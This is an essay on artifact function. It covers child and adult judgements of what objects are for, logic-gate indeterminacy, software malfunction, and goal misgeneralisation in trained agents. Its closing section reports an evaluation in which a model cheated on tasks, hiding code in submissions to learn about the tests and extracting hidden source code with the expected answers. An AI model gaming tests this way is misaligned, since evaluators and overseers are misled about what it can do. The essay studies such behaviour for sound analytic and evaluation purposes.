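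In the stories described in *The Essence of Artifacts* (Kelemen and Carey, 2007), a second character got hold of the object before anyone had used it for its original purpose. For example, someone made a thing to eat dinner on, but someone else threw it to people in the park, and the children had to choose between "plate" and "frisbee". The adults therefore can't have been judging by how the object itself had been used. The four-year-olds were at chance in one study and just above it in another, and many had trouble remembering who had made the object and why.

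The adults' answers favour the designer over the user, but they don't favour intention over a history of selection. A new teapot usually comes from a long line of teapots that people copied because they were good for making tea, so Millikan could also say that it is for making tea. A story like the one about the untested coin acceptors in Panama City would test whether people go by intention or selection. If participants said that the surviving acceptors were for detecting balboas, they would be going by selection, because nobody at the company had intended that.

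### What it is and what it is for

Matan and Carey asked only what the object was. In 2002 German and Johnson asked five-year-olds both what an object was and what it was for. The objects were unfamiliar, and in each case the maker had given the object away and its new owner had put it to a different use. When asked what an object was really for, the children chose the maker's purpose and the owner's about equally often. But when the maker and the owner had different names for it, they preferred the maker's. They may have thought that the maker has the right to name a thing, without thinking that the maker also decides what it is for. Kelemen and Carey mention the same possibility for some of the four-year-olds who said "plate".

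In *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*, Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) made the comparison more exact by asking both questions about the same drawings. In one story, Jack made an object for catching goldfish, Sally uses it for carrying bottles, and it is really good for both. In another version, everyone uses it for carrying bottles. The researchers chose four objects for which at least 85 per cent of adults in a preliminary test had found the two functions equally plausible, so their structure gave no reason to prefer either function.

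In the first experiment, 40 undergraduates and 80 children aged four or six had to say what each object was really for. In the second, the same numbers of new participants had to say what it really was, a "bottle carrier" or a "fish catcher". The table gives the average number of answers, out of four, that followed the maker's purpose. Random guessing would give an average of two.

| Age group | What is it for? One other user | What is it for? Everyone uses it | What is it? One other user | What is it? Everyone uses it |
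|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Six-year-olds | 2.05 | 1.70 | 2.85 | 1.40 |
| Adults | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.00 |

Adults favoured the designer on both questions, even when everyone else used the object differently. The children favoured the designer only when they were deciding what the object was and just one person used it differently. Otherwise their answers were statistically no different from guessing.

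Still, between 19 and 25 per cent of the adults' answers followed the present use. Earlier results were also mixed. According to Kelemen and Carey, most of the adults German and Johnson first tested chose the maker's function on half of the trials or fewer. Kelemen and Carey suspect a problem with the objects in the stories. By contrast, in work Kelemen published in 1999, adults chose the original function 86 per cent of the time and four-year-olds 61 per cent, as German and Defeyter (2000) report in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*.

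Researchers also disagree about the effect of shared use. A fountain pen is still a pen if one person stirs coffee with it, but that might be because everybody else writes with pens, not because somebody designed it for writing. *The Role of Information About "Convention," "Design," and "Goal" in Representing Artificial Kinds* (German, Truxaw and Defeyter, 2007) describes two earlier tests of this idea. Siegal and Callanan found that adults tended to go by shared use, while Kelemen found that they went by design. The bottle carrier experiments support Kelemen, but they had only 20 adults in each group and don't explain why Siegal and Callanan got the opposite result.

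German and colleagues give a reason why shared use should matter more to what a thing is than to what it is for. Nothing about a chair's shape requires the word "chair", so people have to agree on the name to understand each other, but they don't have to agree on a use in the same way. Someone can successfully carry bottles in a goldfish trap without making the kind of mistake a person makes by calling a chair a table. This explanation fits the children's answers but not those of the adults, who followed the designer about equally often whichever question they heard.

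The wording may have influenced the adults too. Both test questions contained the word "really", which people often use to set aside how a thing looks or how someone happens to be using it. A person who says the object is "really" a fish catcher might still call it a bottle carrier when asking Sally to pass it.

### When structure and intention conflict

The goldfish trap was equally suited to both jobs, so the experiments could not show what happens when an object's structure suits one purpose much better than another. Other studies address this question, but their results don't all agree. Kelemen and Carey describe one by Lance Rips in which adults heard about an object that had the features of an umbrella but that its creator had intended as a lampshade. They judged it to be a lampshade, which suggests that they gave the designer's intention more weight than the object's structure.

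Malt and Johnson got a different result in 1992. They described an object manufactured and sold to carry people over water for work or recreation. It was a rubber sphere pulled by a team of dolphins, with a large suction cup to hold it in place. People did not judge it to be a boat, even though it had the intended function of one.

Kelemen and Carey reply that the participants probably didn't believe the story, because people know how to build better boats and doubt that anyone would design one like this. On their account, people look for the best explanation of everything they know about an object, and use its structure as evidence of what its designer wanted. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any influence of structure can count as an indirect influence of intention. A fairer test would be to give participants good evidence that the designer was serious, such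 as an interview with him, and see whether they still refused to call the object a boat.

An opposing theory, known as HIPE, holds that people judge an object's function directly from its structure and what somebody does with it, and that design history influences the judgment only indirectly. If people know the structure and the action fully, the designer's purpose should make no further difference. It matters when they are unsure about either, because it helps them work it out. Experiments that varied design history, structure and use have supported these predictions.

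HIPE is most convincing when the question is whether a device works. Someone who wants to know whether a goldfish trap will carry six bottles can inspect the handle and the floor, and will learn nothing more from knowing what Jack intended. The theory has more trouble explaining the adults who called the trap a fish catcher even though they knew it was good for both jobs. Its supporters could say that two equally good uses leave the function unclear, so people use the designer's intention to choose between them.

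Information about design can also override structure when people choose a tool. In an experiment by DiYanni and Kelemen, three-year-olds had to choose between two objects to crush a cookie, one like a pestle and well suited to the job, the other fluffy. Kelemen and Carey report that the experimenters could get the children to choose the fluffy one only by telling them, misleadingly, that it was "made for" crushing cookies. Two-year-olds did not respond this way. The older children may have cared about the designer's purpose for its own sake, or they may have trusted an adult who seemed to know that the fluffy object would work.

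### How a known function gets in the way

People's ideas about function also affect what they can do with an object. In a 1945 experiment, the psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to fix a candle to a vertical surface using a box of tacks and some matches. The best solution was to use the box as a platform. People were slower and less likely to think of this if the box was full of tacks when they first saw it. Duncker called the effect functional fixedness.

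German and Defeyter gave a similar task to 60 children aged five, six and seven. The children had to help a toy bear reach a high shelf. A tower of bricks was too low unless they turned a wooden box over and built the tower on top of it. The bricks and other objects started inside the box for half of the children and beside it for the other half. Each group had ten children of each age, though the researchers excluded one seven-year-old's results because of an error. The times are averages for the children who used the box.

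| Age | Objects inside box: used it as a support | Average time | Objects beside box: used it as a support | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 60% | 44.5 seconds | 80% | 55.8 seconds |
| Six | 60% | 113.8 seconds | 90% | 50.7 seconds |
| Seven | 40% | 115.3 seconds | 89% | 28.9 seconds |

Seeing the box used as a container slowed the six- and seven-year-olds but not the five-year-olds, who solved the problem faster than the older children in that condition. The groups were very small, and only four seven-year-olds solved the problem when the box was full. German and Defeyter repeated the experiment with 100 children, aged five and seven, and got a clearer result. The proportion of seven-year-olds who used the box fell from 89 per cent when it was empty to 18 per cent when it was full, while the proportion of five-year-olds barely changed, from 65 to 64 per cent.

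German and Defeyter suggest that young children accept any goal of a user as a possible function, while older children tie an object more closely to one original purpose. Defeyter and German (2003) again found evidence that young children don't yet treat the designer's purpose as central. If so, five-year-olds treat function much as Preston does when she gives users' purposes as much weight as designers', and this view helps them reach the shelf.

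The box task doesn't show that the older children were thinking about a designer. Nobody asked them what the box was for, and a box full of bricks shows what someone is using it for as well as what its maker intended. A strong memory of how people usually use boxes could produce the same delay. Kelemen and Carey also argue that if fixedness came from thinking about design, children who favoured the designer in their judgements should have been worse at finding new uses. Kelemen looked for this pattern among three- to five-year-olds and didn't find it. Defeyter asked children to list uses for familiar objects such as bricks, and seven-year-olds kept to the conventional ones more than five-year-olds did. The difference disappeared when she told them that new uses were acceptable, so the older children may just have learned to give conventional answers.

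### Objects that never worked and objects that broke

Broken objects provide a different test because they can no longer do what they were made to do. In *How Children And Adults Name Broken Objects* (2002), Kemler Nelson, Herron and Morris compared objects that had broken with objects that seemed to have been designed in a way that could never work. If people go by the designer's purpose, they should give a broken object the same name as a working one, but not give that name to an object that could never have worked.

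Adults and ten-year-olds favoured the broken objects, even when they had only just learned the name. Their judgements support the subsective reading of "malfunctioning", on which a malfunctioning telephone is still a telephone. They also count against the idea that people name things by what they can do now. Younger children didn't make the distinction in the first two of the four studies. According to Defeyter and colleagues, the youngest children made it only for familiar kinds of object, so they may have relied on having seen broken examples before.

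These studies were again about what to call the object. Someone who calls an object a broken clock is saying both that it is a clock and that it doesn't work. The first judgement may depend on what the maker intended, but the second depends on whether the object now keeps time.

### What the judgements can settle

These experiments are evidence about how people use the names of artifacts and the phrase "what it is for". Anyone who claims to describe the everyday concept of function has to account for them. For example, they count against the claim that adults simply let the current user decide what a device is for.

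These findings have less force against a philosopher who wants to correct the everyday concept. Preston argues that favouring the designer is arbitrary, and the finding that most adults do so doesn't make it less arbitrary. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, assumes that people typically think an artifact's function depends on its maker's intentions, and argues that this common understanding is fatally flawed. A survey couldn't refute Millikan either, since she compares her definition of function to the scientific definition of gold.

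People who think artifact functions depend on human practices can reply that the comparison with gold is unfair. Gold had the same atomic number before anyone had a word for it, but a metal disc is money only because people accept it as money. If functions depend on us the way money does, what a community thinks a device is for may partly determine its function, not just be evidence of it.

This is a good reason to take ordinary judgement more seriously for coin acceptors than for gold. But a practice consists mainly of what people do, such as ordering devices, repairing them, complaining about them and passing laws about them, as New York did with its fire escapes. A student who answers a question about a drawing for course credit isn't taking part in a practice of using the object drawn, because there is no such practice. It would be more informative to find out whether sellers in Panama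 send the two-bitser back when it accepts a US quarter.

People's judgements are similarly limited as evidence about whether artifacts exist at all. *Teleology Beyond Explanation* cites research by Rose and Schaffer suggesting that people are more inclined to count a piece of metal attached to a piece of wood as a single object if they think it has a purpose, such as driving in nails. Baker and van Inwagen could both accept this result and still disagree about whether there is a hammer there or only particles.

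Even if functions depend on practices, people can't make a device work by agreeing that it does. A bug zapper may be for killing mosquitoes because its makers and buyers all say so, but someone still has to count mosquitoes to find out whether it kills them.

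## Whether physics settles which task a mechanism performs

We can test a device that kills mosquitoes by counting the dead ones, but it is harder to know what to count for a logic gate, one of the small circuits that make up a computer. Two engineers can use a voltmeter to measure everything the gate does and still disagree about which task it performs.

### One gate and two readings

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output. Each voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To treat the gate as a computing device, someone has to decide which voltage stands for 1 and which for 0.

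| Inputs | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate is an AND gate. If low means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave a very similar example in about 1950. Nothing about the gate favours one reading over the other, which Fresco and colleagues call the indeterminacy of computation.

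The problem does not arise for some devices. A NOT gate turns low into high and high into low, and it remains a NOT gate when someone swaps the labels. Logicians call such functions self-dual. Of the 16 possible two-input functions, only four are self-dual, and all four ignore one of the inputs. Every two-input gate that uses both inputs can therefore be read as computing either of two functions. Self-dual functions become rarer as inputs are added, and with five inputs only one function in 65,536 is self-dual.

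Engineers could agree to read high voltage as 1 but still disagree about which voltages count as high. In an example that Fresco and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, a device distinguishes three ranges of voltage. Its output is in the top range if both inputs are, in the bottom range if both inputs are, and in the middle range otherwise. The device computes AND if only the top range counts as 1, and OR if the middle range does too.

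The same ambiguity arises with quantities that vary smoothly. A box whose output voltage is the sum of its input voltages adds if the voltages stand for numbers directly, but multiplies if they stand for logarithms, as a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. Fresco and colleagues make the same point about part of a neurone that helps locusts escape from approaching objects.

This doesn't mean that any object computes whatever an observer likes. For Fresco and colleagues, which physical quantities count as inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis that evidence can weigh against. Once those quantities are chosen for the two-input gate, swapping the labels gives only AND or OR.

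### Changing the goal

If everyone agrees to read high as 1, the gate is an AND gate. Whether it is working still depends on its specification, which states the output somebody needs for each pair of inputs. The table compares the gate with three specifications, including XNOR, which requires a 1 when the two inputs match.

| Inputs | What the gate gives | AND requires | XNOR requires | OR requires |
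|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rows the gate gets right | | 4 | 3 | 2 |

As with the coin acceptor, whether the gate makes errors also depends on the conditions in which it is used. It fails as an XNOR gate only when both inputs are 0, so it would never make that error in a machine where at least one input is always 1.

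So the gate's task is relative to a labelling of what its voltages stand for, and its success is relative to a specification of what its outputs ought to be. A buyer can avoid labels by specifying in volts that the output must be high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. The gate meets that specification whatever anyone takes the voltages to mean. But another buyer can write a different specification in volts that the gate fails. The two-bitser's specification changed in this way when it moved to Panama.

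Confusing labels with specifications can make a working gate look faulty. If a technician starts reading low as 1 but still expects AND, the gate gives the expected output for only two of the four input combinations, instead of all four. If he also translates the specification, AND becomes OR and all four outputs are correct again.

### What could settle the reading

One proposal is that the contents of the voltages, or what they represent, determine which function the gate computes. According to Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, the philosopher Mark Sprevak argues that nobody can tell whether such a gate computes AND or OR without knowing whether the high voltage represents 1 or 0. Shagrir argues that we also need to know what task the whole system carries out, because its contents derive from that task. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) again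 argues that because one system can implement several computations at once, its contents distinguish them.

This proposal needs a theory of representation, and philosophers disagree even about what a frog's signal represents. It may also be circular. Many people hope computation will help explain how brain states come to represent things, but it can't if we need to know what the states represent before we can say what the brain computes.

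In *Computation without Representation* (2008), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to function instead. He identifies computational states by what they do in a mechanism, without mentioning what they represent. For a gate, that means looking at what its inputs and output are connected to. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini accepts that Shagrir's three-range system implements more than one computation, and says that the context determines which of them explains most. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf also consider the device's functions in its more distant surroundings when they need to.

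Dewhurst thinks a gate's physical profile settles what it computes. He compares a gate like the one above with one whose output is low only when both inputs are low. With suitable labels, either could serve as an AND gate. But when each receives one high and one low voltage, the first gives a low output and the second a high one, so we can distinguish them without labels. In his view, "AND" and "OR" only describe the logical operations people use the gates for.

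Fresco and colleagues object that, on this view, an electrical AND gate doesn't compute the same function as one that runs on water pressure, or as another electrical AND gate that works at a different voltage. Dewhurst accepts that his argument may imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, and admits that he isn't sure how best to reply. One option is to let experts decide which physical differences matter, so that voltage might count but temperature might not. Without a limit like this, the view conflicts with the ordinary idea that one program can run on many different machines.

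Fresco and colleagues don't think the indeterminacy needs to be eliminated. A neuroscientist who claims that a group of cells computes AND rather than OR must give a reason from outside those cells, such as what neighbouring cells do. They also speculate that the brain exploits the indeterminacy by using one structure for several tasks.

### One gate in two machines

These views differ most clearly about a gate installed in two different machines. Frances Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* describes Shagrir's example of a system that controls an arm. In one set-up the arm moves if at least one of two sensors is stimulated, and in the other it moves only if both are. Shagrir says we would call the system an OR gate in the first case and an AND gate in the second.

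The two-input gate could do both jobs. Its output is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. Suppose one machine has sensors that send a high voltage when pressed and a motor that runs on a high voltage. The motor then runs only if someone presses both sensors. In a second machine, the sensors send a low voltage when pressed and the motor runs on a low voltage, so pressing either sensor is enough.

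| What fixes the task | Machine that needs both sensors | Machine that needs either sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Contents (Shagrir, Sprevak) | AND, if high represents "pressed" | OR, if low represents "pressed" |
| Function in the wider system (Piccinini) | AND is the useful explanation | OR is the useful explanation |
| Physical profile alone (Dewhurst) | One computation, which people use as AND | The same computation, which people use as OR |
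| Nothing in the gate itself (Fresco and colleagues) | Indeterminate, but the machine gives a reason to say AND | Indeterminate, but the machine gives a reason to say OR |

The appeals to contents and to function agree here, and may often do so, since teleosemantic theories derive content from function. *Miscomputing Individualistically* sides with Dewhurst on one point, that a system's role in something larger makes no difference to what it computes. Egan has more at stake because she is a realist about computation, though she regards content as a "gloss", a convenient way of describing a system. Shagrir's *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* challenges her to show that she can deal with cases like this and remain a realist.

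None of these answers determines whether the arm ought to move. Suppose the arm drives a factory press, and the owner wants it to move only when a worker has one hand on each sensor, so that neither hand can be under the press. If an installer fits the parts from the other machine, the press will come down when the worker touches only one sensor. Dewhurst can say the gate's computation hasn't changed and Shagrir can say it has, but both would agree that the press is dangerous.

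### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In the usual sense, a computer miscomputes when it carries out a computation but gets it wrong. In 1950 Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which come from mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, which can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that repeatedly typed "0 = 1" could make an error of conclusion on every line without making any errors of functioning.

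*A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes errors of conclusion as failures in a program's design. Turing's notion was broader: he pointed out that a machine that reasons from past cases must be expected to reach some false conclusions, and that these need not come from a fault in its design.

In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) argue that malfunction, as philosophers of artifacts usually understand it, is only one type of miscomputation. The table lists their four classes, as Buda and colleagues report them, with invented examples about a shop's program that multiplies price by quantity.

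| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | People responsible for different stages misunderstand each other | The designer thinks the shop wants to add a delivery charge to the price |
| Failure | Someone states a requirement wrongly or implements it badly | The designer understands the request but chooses a method that adds |
| Slip | The code contains an error of syntax or meaning | The programmer types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign |
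| Operational malfunction | The hardware fails while the program is running | A faulty memory chip changes a digit |

All four could put the same wrong total on a receipt, so the classification depends on how the error came about. Buda and colleagues find slips the least interesting because programming tools now catch them. Those tools would catch a missing bracket, but probably not the plus sign, because "x + y" is valid code.

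Piccinini counts errors of design, programming and use as miscomputations, along with hardware faults. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that none of these are miscomputations. He says that design errors are the fault of people, and that the machine correctly carries out whatever they gave it. The harder case is a gate that changes with wear. Suppose each input is 0 or 5 volts, and the output is high if the inputs add up to more than 7.5 volts. Both inputs must then be high, so if high stands for 1, the gate computes AND. If wear lowers the threshold to 4 volts, one high input is enough, and the gate computes OR.

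Piccinini can say that the gate miscomputes, because its function was to compute AND. Dewhurst replies that the gate is following the rule built into its physical structure, which has changed. He is willing to call the gate a malfunctioning component, but not to say that it miscomputes.

His conclusion follows if the gate's present structure sets the standard for its computation. But then no gate could ever compute wrongly, just as a coin acceptor could never fail if its goal were to accept whatever it accepts. To call the worn gate a malfunctioning component, he needs another standard, such as what its makers built it to do. By that standard, the gate now gives the wrong output in two of the four rows of its truth table, whether or not we call those outputs miscomputations.

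### Whether software can malfunction

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) discuss a program whose writer meant it to calculate x × y but accidentally made it calculate x + y. It runs exactly as written. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 where the user needed 12. Across all 100 pairs of digits from 0 to 9, it returns the correct sum every time but the correct product only twice, for 0 and 0 and for 2 and 2. A tester who tried only those two pairs would find nothing wrong.

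Floridi and colleagues argue that no copy of this program malfunctions. They say an artifact can malfunction in two ways. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of things of its type, as when a car's starter motor has missing teeth. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has a harmful side effect that normal things of its type don't have, as when a camera takes good pictures but overheats. The harm must be avoidable, so car exhaust doesn't count as long as drivers have no comparable alternative.

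The argument that software can't dysfunction then has three steps:

1. A copy dysfunctions only if it performs worse than people can expect of copies of its type.
2. All copies of a piece of software have the same instructions, so they perform equally well unless something else interferes.
3. If something does interfere, such as a broken chip or a faulty compiler (the program that translates code for the machine), the fault lies there.

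Floridi and colleagues argue similarly about side effects. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one that Windows needed to start up, and several thousand computers failed to start. The fault was in the update's design, so there were no normal copies to compare with the harmful ones. Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, if another program could do the same job without the side effect. But they attribute even this to errors of design or specification.

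The second step is open to an objection. Suppose a scratched disc changes one instruction in a copy of a program. Floridi and colleagues can blame the disc. But if someone then transfers the damaged copy to a perfect computer, it will go on producing wrong results with no hardware at fault. Floridi and colleagues could reply that it is no longer a copy of the same program, because its instructions are different, but this saves the argument only by refusing to count any defective copy as a copy.

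The multiplication example has a different weakness. Floridi and colleagues say that, strictly, we should judge the program against x + y, because that is what its code computes. But if the code always sets the standard, no program can fall short of it. Baker, who counted the Ford Pinto's badly designed petrol tank as a source of malfunction, would probably judge the program by what its designer intended. Floridi and colleagues are right that repairing one copy is pointless when all of them have the fault, but the same is true of the Pinto. Petricek (2015) points out in *Miscomputation in Software Development* that the notion of malfunction relies on a specification outside the program's code.

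De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument's assumptions that a piece of software is self-contained and that its engineers completely control what the machine does. In practice, software is too complex for anyone to find every fault reliably, and many people and other programs help to create and run it, so its performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. Buda and colleagues agree that the assumptions no longer hold, but reply that de Haas and Houkes move some of the blame to other engineers. In the *EVE Online* case, for example, they say the blame would fall on the Windows engineers who let the update delete the file.

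Petricek adds that large software systems rarely have a full specification, so there may be no agreed answer to what a program should have done. Buda and colleagues propose that an unforeseen use counts as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. They compare Tatsuo Horiuchi, who began making pictures with the drawing tools in the spreadsheet program Excel in 2000, with the ILOVEYOU virus, which used macros, small programs that automate tasks, to steal passwords that same year. At the time, the specification neither included nor forbade either use. The developers later improved the drawing tools and blocked downloaded macros by default. By this definition, the virus caused no miscomputation when it first spread, though its victims already had good reason to say that their computers weren't doing what they wanted.

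## Which goal a trained AI system succeeds or fails at

The programs in the last section followed instructions that somebody had written, even when the instructions were wrong, but nobody writes the rule that a trained AI system follows. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training such systems, a program tries actions in an environment and gets a numerical reward for some of the results. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that it tends to get more reward. People often have to experiment with the resulting rule, called a policy, to find out what it does.

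Someone who asks whether the finished system works may be judging it by any of four goals:

1. what its designers wanted it to do;
2. the training objective, which is the score that the training algorithm used to adjust it;
3. the goal that best describes what it has learned to do; and
4. what its present user asks of it.

These goals rarely differ for a thermostat, because nobody trains it, it does roughly what its makers intended, and most people who buy one want the same thing.

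### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers built to test how well trained systems perform on unfamiliar levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of each level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

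In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system in unfamiliar conditions keeps its abilities but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

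CoinRun agents don't take requests, but we can imagine a game designer who uses one to find out whether a character can get across each level, and who doesn't care about coins.

| Goal | In this case | Agent reaches a coin at the end | Agent runs past a coin halfway along |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Collect the coin | Success | Failure |
| Training objective | Ten points for collecting the coin | Success | Failure |
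| Best description of the behaviour | Move right | Success | Success |
| User's request | Get across the level | Success | Success |

Judging the agent by the designers' goal or by the training objective gives the same result here, but the two goals are different. An agent that had memorised a route through every training level would earn full reward but would disappoint designers who wanted it to cope with new levels. Langosco and colleagues say that agents tend to memorise like this when their training levels lack variety.

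The designers' goal is also less clear than it seems. The 2018 paper describes it as to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level", which doesn't specify what an agent should do when the coin is somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The reward during training was the same whether the goal was a yellow object or a line, just as state Q was the same for a quarter and a quarter-balboa.

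The agent might have been trying to reach the wall rather than just move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But their training method also produces a "critic", a component that estimates how much reward remains. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and having the coin in view made no discernible difference to them. So "move right" best describes the part that acts, while "get to the wall" best describes the critic.

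If designers and users set the standard, the agent fails its designers but would satisfy the game designer. On the selection view, its goal is to get the coin, because training kept the adjustments that led to coins, and moving right was only a means. Even so, the agent isn't malfunctioning by Millikan's account, since a coin halfway along is outside the conditions in which its earlier versions succeeded. If function depends on present contribution, the answer varies with the larger system the agent contributes to. Langosco and colleagues wanted to demonstrate this kind of failure, so the agent did its job in their experiment by missing the coin. An observer can best predict the agent's next move by assuming that its goal is to move right. The case favours the observer's view for predicting what the agent will do, and the selection view for explaining why it runs right at all.

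### What later work found

Small changes to the training levels make a large difference to what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the levels had it in a random place. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Every version rewarded the agent for getting the coin, so we can tell little about what a system will learn from its training objective unless we also know the situations in which it was applied.

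Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often an agent in *CoinRun* gets the coin by accident. Their standard agent, which had only seen coins at the end of levels, collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A policy that chose at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

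Armstrong and colleagues also tried a proprietary method that looks for several goals consistent with the original rewards. It explored levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward there, and found two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between the goals by picking one of two pictures, each typical of success at one goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. A version that pursued both goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent.

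They present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, which seems too strong. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and it had practised on levels of the new kind, which Langosco's agent had not. But the original levels fitted both goals, so the human choice added information, missing from the rewards, about what the designers wanted.

### Whether the system would have acted differently

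Langosco and colleagues used Orseau's comparison of agents and devices to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy has this fault if it earns little reward in new conditions but a goal still describes its behaviour better than a rule does. In a small grid, a policy that reliably went to where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

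In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this kind of test looks only at what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

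0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it steps left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. Stepping right then gives it a chance of only 0.3, and stepping left gives 0.7. A mouse that wants the cheese and has enough trials to learn about the ice will start stepping left. The change has to last long enough for the mouse to find out about it, since even a clever mouse can't adapt to a single slip that it had no reason to expect. By making changes like this one at a time and recording what else changes, Kenton and colleagues can work out which parts of a system make decisions and what outcomes the decisions are for.

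A finished thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. But designers who had known about the cooler would have made a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too warm, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat trained policies the same way. After training, the policy is frozen and usually won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

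In CoinRun, the causal test identifies the coin as the goal. The frozen agent keeps running right when the coin is moved, but an agent trained with the coin in other places learns to look for it. The test therefore supports the selection view for the trained policy. For the thermostat, it supports the view that intentions set the standard, because the designers are the part that would have adapted. Both results require a decision about whether the creation process is part of the system. Abel and colleagues argued that choices like this one make agency depend on a frame.

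The verdict on frozen policies may not apply to every system trained today. A language model can read a message saying that a button's effect has been reversed, and may then press a different button, although nobody has changed the model's settings. This could count as adapting or as following the same rule with a new input. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people adapt when told of a change, and they mention ordinary language as a way to tell them. It would be hard to accept a written warning as a fair test for a person but not for a language model.

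### One model and three scores

The choice of goal can greatly change how capable a system appears to be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models software tasks and compares their results with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. Models usually do better on short tasks than on long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, called its "50% time horizon". A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

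METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

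How cheating runs are counted can change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes.

| How the cheating runs count | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
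|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. By that rule, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR post, says that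 capabilities of this kind are also getting harder to measure.

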